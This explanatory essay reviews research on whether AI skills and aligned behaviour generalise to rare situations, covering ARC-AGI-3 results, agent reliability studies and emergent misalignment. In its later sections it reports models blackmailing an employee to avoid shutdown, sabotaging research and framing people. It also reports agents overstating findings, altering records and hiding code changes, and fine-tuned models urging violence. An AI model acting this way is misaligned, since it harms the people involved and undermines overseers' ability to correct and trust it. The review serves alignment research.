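Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score when ARC-AGI-3 launched, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows that the next models did no better. GPT-6 Astra, covered in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, then scored much higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, but *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a lower figure from ARC Prize for the standard setup.

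| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The standard setup is better for comparing developers because it is the same for all of them. The adapted setup seems fairer for testing whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

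In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not succeed by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. In the standard setup, Astra's notes recorded objects, positions, rules and plans in a shorthand it had made up for the game.

### Transfer or practice

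One explanation is that the model transferred what it had learned elsewhere. Exploring, guessing a rule, testing it and planning ahead are useful in many common tasks. If a model has learned them as general skills, a new game is only a new combination of familiar parts, as the optimistic view predicts.

The other explanation is practice. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could prepare a model for a test without seeing it. A model generates new tasks of the same type and attempts them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the practice tasks may cover the possibilities so densely that the private test contains little that is new. In that case, training has made once-rare tasks common, and the result doesn't show how the model handles situations that remain rare.

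The foundation believes this happened with its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. The puzzles in those tests are coloured grids, which models receive as grids of numbers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The puzzles do use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

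ARC Prize reports no such clue in Astra's case. But a developer could mass-produce practice games as easily as practice puzzles, because the game program registers every win. Targeted preparation can also produce a high score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of a separate competition on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56% with a system that runs offline. Its builders entered it for this particular test, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

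Scores on the two most recent tests suggest that skill at one kind of unfamiliar task need not carry over to another. In ARC Prize's table, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 7.78% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. The gap is consistent with the models having practised the puzzles but not the games. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, and their scoring formula heavily penalizes wasted moves, which could also contribute to the gap.

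Transfer and practice can also work together. Practice on many different games might teach a model a general skill at exploring, much as varied training helped CoinRun agents with new levels and language models with new combinations of skills. In that case, performance on the long tail would depend on how far the benefits of practice extend beyond the tasks practised.

### Proofs that nobody had written

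Open problems in mathematics are more certain to be new to an AI system, because no solution can have been in its training data. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The VP ≠ VNP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no method can compute the permanent, a certain function of a table of numbers, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the table's size. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

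On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to connect every point in a network using links with the lowest total weight. It runs in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices, a combination researchers had sought for decades. The three wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes both results in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

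These results rule out the strongest version of the pessimistic view, that a model can only repeat what it has seen. We would expect them if a model can combine familiar techniques in ways nobody has tried.

They are weaker evidence about rare skills. A proof may be new even though every technique in it appears often in published mathematics. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to practice with checkable answers. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, suspects that the latest models do best in such fields. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls Astra impressive but writes that the key question is how robustly it can model unfamiliar worlds.

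### Inventing a research method

Research on AI itself is a harder test, because checking an idea can require an expensive experiment. The research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that the models had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best initial attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments and overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human method. Both already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

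The agents could measure how much a method helped, so the lack of a measurable goal cannot explain their failure. But each measurement required a training run, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 engine can run more than a thousand frames a second. A developer can therefore give a model millions of practice games far more easily than millions of practice research projects, which, according to the practice explanation, is why models mastered the games first.

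The comparison was also demanding, because the human method worked well enough to publish and most ideas that human researchers try presumably do not. It also involved only one human method, which is a small sample. The models that failed this test were not the ones that solved ARC-AGI-3, so the two results don't show that a single system is very good at games and poor at research.

Other evidence from mid-2026 supports the same conclusion. The company Prime Intellect let several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, run AI experiments without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the most successful techniques all resembled published ones, but some models chose and ran experiments much better than others. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a Princeton project in which agents wrote research papers and human graders rejected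 them.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

### What would tell transfer from practice

The most direct experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one of them without game-like practice tasks, and test both on ARC-AGI-3. If the copy trained without those tasks did nearly as well, the ability must have come from something else. Kandpal and colleagues did the equivalent for facts when they retrained a model without the relevant documents. Only a developer could run this experiment on a large model, but it could also simply publish what kinds of practice tasks it used.

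Outsiders can use a new test in an unfamiliar format to help distinguish transfer from practice. If models do well in the first week, before anyone can build practice tasks for the test, that favours transfer. On ARC-AGI-3, models failed at first and recovered only with the next generation. This favours practice, though a general improvement between generations would look much the same.

It would also help to test whether models can learn tasks that nobody has reason to give them much practice on. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark* has models play an existing card game 10 or 30 times, giving them the rulebook and letting them take notes. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no improvement over 30 plays and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had also scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. If a model that has mastered ARC-AGI-3 learned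 the card game from experience, that would be good evidence of transfer. If it still didn't improve, its skill at ARC-AGI-3 would look much narrower.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A system that writes proofs needs to succeed only once, because a checker can discard its failed attempts. An agent that issues refunds for an airline has no such checker, so it matters how often the agent fails and whether anyone can predict when it will.

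*Accuracy* is the average success rate, and *reliability* concerns how the successes and failures are distributed. Suppose one agent always completes half of its tasks and always fails the rest, while another completes each task half the time. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but a company could rely on the first agent for the tasks it always completes, and couldn't rely on the second for any task.

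In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill, and measure them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Getting the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when repeating a task | Little improvement |
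| Robustness | Coping with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models already cope well with faults and formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Stating a confidence that matches the results and separates successes from failures | Confidence matches results better; separation improved on one benchmark only |
| Safety | Breaking few rules, and doing little harm when breaking them | Markedly fewer violations |

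The study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions, changed data formats or made tools fail 20% of the time.

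Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often handled a broken tool but failed when someone reworded the same request. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

Some of the lack of progress may come from how the study defines consistency. If p is an agent's success rate on one task, its consistency of outcome on that task is

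(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from 10% to 90% on every task starts and ends with a score of 0.64, having passed through 0 on the way. When a model begins to manage tasks that used to be hopeless, it therefore becomes less consistent by this measure, though few users would object. That does not explain the trouble with reworded requests, or the failure on GAIA to give higher confidence to the right answers.

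The study first appeared in February 2026, and the version for that summer's ICML conference adds models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The flat trend therefore ends before the models that mastered the games, so we can't safely assume that those models are equally inconsistent.

### Failures on tasks a model can do

In the quantization model, a network that lacks a skill needed for a task should fail that task every time, apart from lucky guesses. Mixed results on the same task therefore suggest a cause other than a missing skill, although people often attribute unpredictable failures to the lack of some rare skill.

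Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for such cases in records from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and programming tasks that take about 20 rounds of tool use on average. Each of 22 models had attempted each task three times. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with all three runs, 12.5% succeeded every time, 65.0% failed every time and 22.5% had mixed results. Within each mixed case, the runs differed only in the randomness of the model's choices.

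For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. This list represents the usual path to a solution. Lee then scored each run's overlap with the list from 0 to 1. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task.

The difference was undetectable in the first half of a run and appeared only towards the end. The first tool an agent chose did not predict whether it would succeed. After using a tool off the usual path, an agent was 22.7 percentage points more likely to do so again at the next step. Lee concludes that these agents fail by gradually drifting from a path they are able to follow, rather than through one bad decision at the start.

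Drift of this kind would look like brittleness to a user, but more training examples of rare situations might not fix it. Lee suggests watching agents as they work and restarting those that stray. Lee projects that restarting the third of runs that overlap least with the usual path, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. No one has tried this on live agents. The method also needs several successful runs of the same task to define the usual path, and someone facing a truly rare task won't have them.

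The claim that drift causes failure is less certain than Lee's title suggests. An agent that is already stuck for some other reason may start trying unusual tools, so the drift could result from the failure. That would explain equally well why the difference appears late. Lee acknowledges that something else about a run might cause both, and that it would take an experiment to find out.

Whatever caused the mixed results, they show that a model can fail at a task it is capable of completing. But by Lee's counts, only about 15% of failed runs came from combinations with mixed results, and about 85% came from combinations where the model failed all three times. Missing skills could explain many of those failures. Three attempts are too few to be sure, since an agent that succeeds 20% of the time fails three times in a row about half the time.

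Drift might be another form of the long-tail problem. An agent that has made an unusual mistake is in a situation that was rare in its training, and it may lack the skill to recover. He and colleagues' bound describes this danger. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists recovery from basic errors in long workflows among the weaknesses of leading systems. If recovery is a general skill that developers can teach with common mistakes, one improvement would help in many rare situations, but if every kind of mistake needs its own remedy, the long-tail problem remains.

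The software around a model can also hide skills it has. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when the software kept its reasoning after each move and summarized old moves instead of deleting them. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, as MINT reports, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the change to those two settings alone.

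Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one public game by itself and 97.1% when using software that researchers had written for playing such games. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that the model could evidently perceive the game and carry out a good strategy. On a different game, it scored 0% with or without the software.

An agent's unreliability is therefore weak evidence that it has failed to learn rare skills. A better test would be to repeat each task many times and check whether success rates cluster at 0% and 100% or spread out between them. If the success rate on a task stayed near zero across different wordings and setups, that would suggest the agent lacks a skill the task requires.

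### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Measuring reliability through repeated trials becomes impractical when failures are very rare. If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and each further nine of reliability (Karpathy calls this progression the "march of nines") takes ten times as many. A model that answers a billion requests could fail a thousand times even if its failure rate is one in a million.

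Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such failures from near misses. Their method has four steps:

1. For each query in a test set, estimate the probability that the model would respond in the unwanted way. If the unwanted response is a specific text, one can calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, even if the model never actually produces that text.
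2. Keep only the queries with the highest probabilities, since these show how the worst cases are distributed.
3. Find how the highest probability rises with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from shorter records, implies that the largest values in a sample often grow in a regular way. Here, if p is the probability for the worst of n queries, −log p falls roughly as a power of n.
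4. Extend this line to the number of queries the model will receive in use.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of failure, and the tenth worst has a 1 in 10⁸ chance. The tenth worst of 1,000 is roughly as bad as the expected worst of 100, so a tenfold increase in queries shrank the exponent from 8 to 6, or by a quarter. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase, it will be about 2.5 for the worst of a million queries, which is a chance of about 1 in 340. Yet running each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have produced no failures.

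Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of this kind for behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. They could predict the worst cases among up to a thousand times as many queries as they had used to make the forecast.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use. A pandemic, or a user trying to make the model fail, would break that assumption. The method also requires someone to specify the unwanted behaviour in advance. For an agent that works for hours, estimating even one of the probabilities could take many expensive runs.

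The forecast also depends on rare failures having milder versions among ordinary queries. If a weakness affects many inputs to different degrees, it will show up in the worst queries of a modest test. But suppose a model lacks one isolated skill that only one input in ten million requires, and handles every other input perfectly. A test of a thousand queries would almost certainly contain no sign of the gap, and extending the line would not reveal it.

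## Whether intended behaviour carries over to rare situations in language models

Developers teach a language model how to behave mostly after it has learned to predict text. They *fine-tune* it, or train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant admits uncertainty or refuses to help with a crime. These examples can't cover every situation. They may include no dangerous requests in Khmer, for instance, and no cases where the model reads in an email that its operator plans to replace it.

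If good behaviour is a collection of separate habits, as skills are in the quantization model, fine-tuning should leave gaps wherever it had few examples. If it instead rests on shared structure, such as a general tendency to be honest, a small amount of training should change the model's behaviour in many situations at once, including some that no example covered, though the change could be for the worse.

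### Bad code and bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas.

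*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked how to make money fast, the model that had learned bad car advice suggested ideas including robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The paper also cites work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost perfectly coherent.

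Fine-tuning on *correct* answers in the same fields did not have this effect, so fine-tuning in general was not the cause. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so the loss of safety training does not fully explain the effect. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This caused broad misalignment even though each reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example.

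Training on examples of insecure code also changed the model's answers about money, politics and people. This is hard to explain if behaviour consists of separate habits, because the model would then have learned to write insecure code and otherwise stayed the same. The examples must have changed something that governs both its code and its other answers.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the misalignment with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into many features, each of which tends to be active on a particular kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then *steered* the model with each one by adding it to the network's activity or subtracting it. Adding a feature they named "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed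 misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

Their explanation resembles Gwern's account of why a network learns addition instead of memorizing sums. To predict text, a model has to learn the way many kinds of characters talk. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice is an easy way to fit thousands of bad answers, but that character also behaves badly in other ways.

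Later work broadly supports this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and could raise misalignment as high as 62% by steering with a single feature. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an opposite feature, associated with the model's usual helpful manner. The feature became less active after bad training, and restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1%.

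Shared structure is not reassuring in itself, because the wrong tendency may carry over, as it did for the CoinRun agent. When a model's character is shared across situations, training on one batch of poor examples can cause bad behaviour in situations that nobody thought to test. With health advice, broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were wrong. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, although the tests found no misalignment at that level.

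Fixing misalignment can generalise in the same way. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost entirely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and training on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. General misalignment and the specific habit of writing insecure code therefore seem partly separate, and fixing one may leave some of the other.

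*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about quick repairs. In its experiments too, a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately, largely because of the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

### How far the effect reaches

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) think that describing the models as having an evil character is an overstatement. Before any bad training, they recorded the models' internal activity on the training prompts and averaged it. They then measured how far the activity on each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After the bad training, the models tended to give more harmful answers to the test prompts that had been closer to the average. Over 12 combinations of model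 and training set, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before the bad training.

These correlations are for groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance must predict behaviour on a single prompt less well than −0.73 suggests. Still, models that had only been told to act evil showed no such consistent trend, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't just switch a model to a new character.

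Misalignment also depended on the form of the examples. The same harmful content caused about half as much misalignment when written as code as when written as advice, which is closer to the test questions. Bad medical advice and bad financial advice changed one model's internal activity in similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but the changes from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model that had learned bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

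These results seem to reflect a few general tendencies that weaken as situations become less like the training examples, rather than isolated habits or a single switch between good and evil. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found misalignment that was broad but uneven, with a moderate to high overlap between the internal changes on training prompts and on test prompts. If the effects of good training weaken in the same way as those of bad training, they will be weakest in the most unusual situations.

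Models also differ greatly in how easily narrow training shifts their behaviour. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. They tested the models on eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out test questions from the field of the training data. Their score for each kind is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves.

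Average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 and had no clear relation to model size. The model that scored near zero has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left most of its mechanism for combining words unchanged, so its low score may not be a sign of robust character. The model with the highest score lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. But models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero, which rules out the test questions themselves as the main cause.

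### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Developers have also run the opposite experiment, training models on good behaviour and testing them in situations unlike the training examples. Many of these studies use a set of related tests for what the AI company Anthropic calls *agentic misalignment*. In one test, a model working as an email agent finds out that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the employee. Anthropic had deliberately left them no other way to achieve their goals, and at the time it knew of no such case in real use.

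*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats with a user, whereas the email agent reads messages and uses tools by itself. The researchers think that the models, lacking relevant examples, acted as an AI in a dramatic story would, based on their original training text. Consistent with this, misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

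The habit view predicts this kind of gap, but attempts to close it did not turn out as that view predicts. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Added training examples | Size in tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI acts properly in dilemmas much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
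| The same, but the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a *user* who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice to users, in which the AI itself faces no dilemma and uses no tools, worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the tests. This suggests that models don't learn conduct situation by situation, because then the examples most like the tests should have helped most. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader automated assessment.

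Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods instead. A good test score can therefore mean that a model has learned a narrow habit for that test.

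The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons. Before training, Claude had rewritten the advice to fit its constitution, the document that describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of misaligned choices was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the decisions in the answers as well as the explanations.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested more directly whether an explanation affects what a model learns from its examples. They trained two copies of a small model on different documents. The first set attributed an assistant's taste in cheese to a preference for affordable things, and the second to a fondness for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations expressing this taste, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable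 art, clothes and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The cheese conversations fit both values equally well, much as the training levels in CoinRun fit two goals. The game-playing agents learned only from rewards, but a language model can also learn from a description of the intended goal. A developer might therefore not need to construct every rare situation in which two goals conflict, if someone can state the intended goal and the model applies that statement to its own behaviour.

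The method also reduced agentic misalignment. Training two models first on documents explaining why an AI should accept being replaced, and then on ordinary conversations, cut misaligned choices from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on conversations that included written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. With enough of those conversations, however, the second model's rate came close to zero without any documents.

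The researchers took five rules and added either explanations or more detailed subrules, keeping the two versions equally long. Both versions reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. One model did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

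OpenAI researchers found that good behaviour can spread between subjects much as bad behaviour does. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced a small part of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests than one given the same amount of ordinary training. When the added conversations were only about health, the model also became less deceptive in other subjects. When they included nothing about health or science, its answers about health still improved.

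### Whether good conduct survives further training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened much earlier, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about AIs that behave well. They then tested the models by asking them to choose between a good and a bad action. On questions that resembled the documents, the models chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. On questions from sources that the documents had not covered, the rates were 6% and 40%.

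Documents about AIs that behave *badly* raised the first figure from 45% to 51% and left the second unchanged. The benefit of the good documents largely lasted through later training in conversation. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

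OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents from Tice and colleagues, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. The documents about good AIs still helped on multiple-choice questions like those in the original study. Their advantage over documents about bad AIs mostly disappeared in ordinary chats, and the documents made no significant difference when the model acted as an agent in tests. Both kinds of document improved behaviour on some chat tests, perhaps because both made questions of right and wrong more prominent.

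OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of the documents, while Tice and colleagues used more than 5 billion. OpenAI also left all safety examples out of the later training to isolate the documents' effect, whereas Tice and colleagues included well over 100,000. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution survived reinforcement learning, but their tasks rewarded harmless behaviour. Possibly a general tendency lasts only if later training keeps using it. None of these experiments tested that directly, and it would matter a great deal for models that spend most of their later training on code and mathematics.

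### Gaps in rarely used languages

The clearest measured gap in safe behaviour is in languages with little text online. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three models harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages.

| Share of web text | Examples | Harmful requests refused |
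|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | English, Polish, Japanese | 87.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | Greek, Hindi, Persian | 78.9% |
| Under 0.1% | Khmer, Swahili, Yoruba | 43.9% |

The models might not have detected that the requests in rare languages were harmful. To check, the researchers averaged the models' internal activity on harmful requests in the common languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a direction that separates the two kinds of request. Removing this direction from the models' activity greatly reduced refusals, so it affects what the models do as well as reflecting what they detect.

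The same direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare languages, usually well, even where the models rarely refused. But the signal was weaker there and often fell below the level that normally leads to a refusal. Strengthening it restored many of the refusals, but not all. This suggests that the concept of a harmful request had carried over from common languages to rare ones, but that the step from recognizing such a request to refusing it had carried over only partly.

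This kind of failure may be fixable with little data. The researchers adjusted the threshold for each rare language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, and strengthened the signal only for requests above it. The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. More varied training is another option. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani found in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) that training on examples in several languages can make models safer without lowering their general performance.

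All three models in the language study had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the size of the gap may be quite different in the largest systems.

### Missing habit, incompetence or wrong goal

A language model can respond badly in an unusual situation because it is incompetent, because it has the wrong goal, or because it has the relevant knowledge and abilities but isn't in the habit of using them there.

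To test for incompetence, a study can give the model a harmless task of the same difficulty in the same setting. In the language study, the models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the rare languages, so they had not stopped responding normally. Because the researchers counted only refusals, however, a muddled reply to a dangerous request counted as a failure to refuse even if it couldn't help anyone. Measuring how useful the answers were would show how much of the gap is dangerous.

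Internal measurements can help to identify when a model answers a harmful request because it lacks a habit of refusing. If the network represents the request as harmful and a small intervention restores the refusal, the model mainly lacks a reliable connection between recognising harm and refusing. An unusual goal is not needed to explain the failure, because the model answers requests nearly all the time.

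The blackmail tests look more like cases of a wrong goal, since the models used what they had learned to prevent their own replacement. But the goal often came from the test itself. In one example, the model's instructions were to serve American interests, and it reasoned that it couldn't do so once it was shut down. The model lacked restraint in how it pursued that goal. Anthropic also found that models preferred ethical ways of achieving their goals when the scenario allowed them, which suggests that the blackmail was a means to an end.

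Researchers could test why the model resorts to blackmail by removing the threat of replacement but leaving the evidence of the affair. If the blackmail stops, it probably served to prevent the replacement. If it continues, the model may be acting out a familiar kind of story. Changing the assigned goal as well would show whether the model protects itself only to pursue that goal or regardless of its instructions. The researchers would have to run each version many times because results can vary from run to run.

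Shah and colleagues use a rough test of whether a little extra training quickly fixes the failure. This test is good at detecting incompetence but cannot separate a missing habit from a wrong goal, because in both cases the model is already able to behave well. A more informative test is to fix the failure in one setting and then try the model in others that look different but where misbehaviour would serve the same suspected goal. If the model lacked a habit, the remaining failures should depend mostly on how unfamiliar each setting is. If it has a wrong goal and the training only taught it not to pursue that goal in one setting, the failures should be concentrated where misbehaviour serves the goal.

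Any such study has to account for the possibility that a model behaves better because it recognizes a test. OpenAI points out that documents about AI alignment could make models better at recognizing tests without making them better behaved. Tests that closely resemble ordinary work reduce this problem. In simulated deployments of this kind, Anthropic more recently found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Training a model not to do one of these things, and then measuring how often it does the others, would directly test whether they have a common cause.
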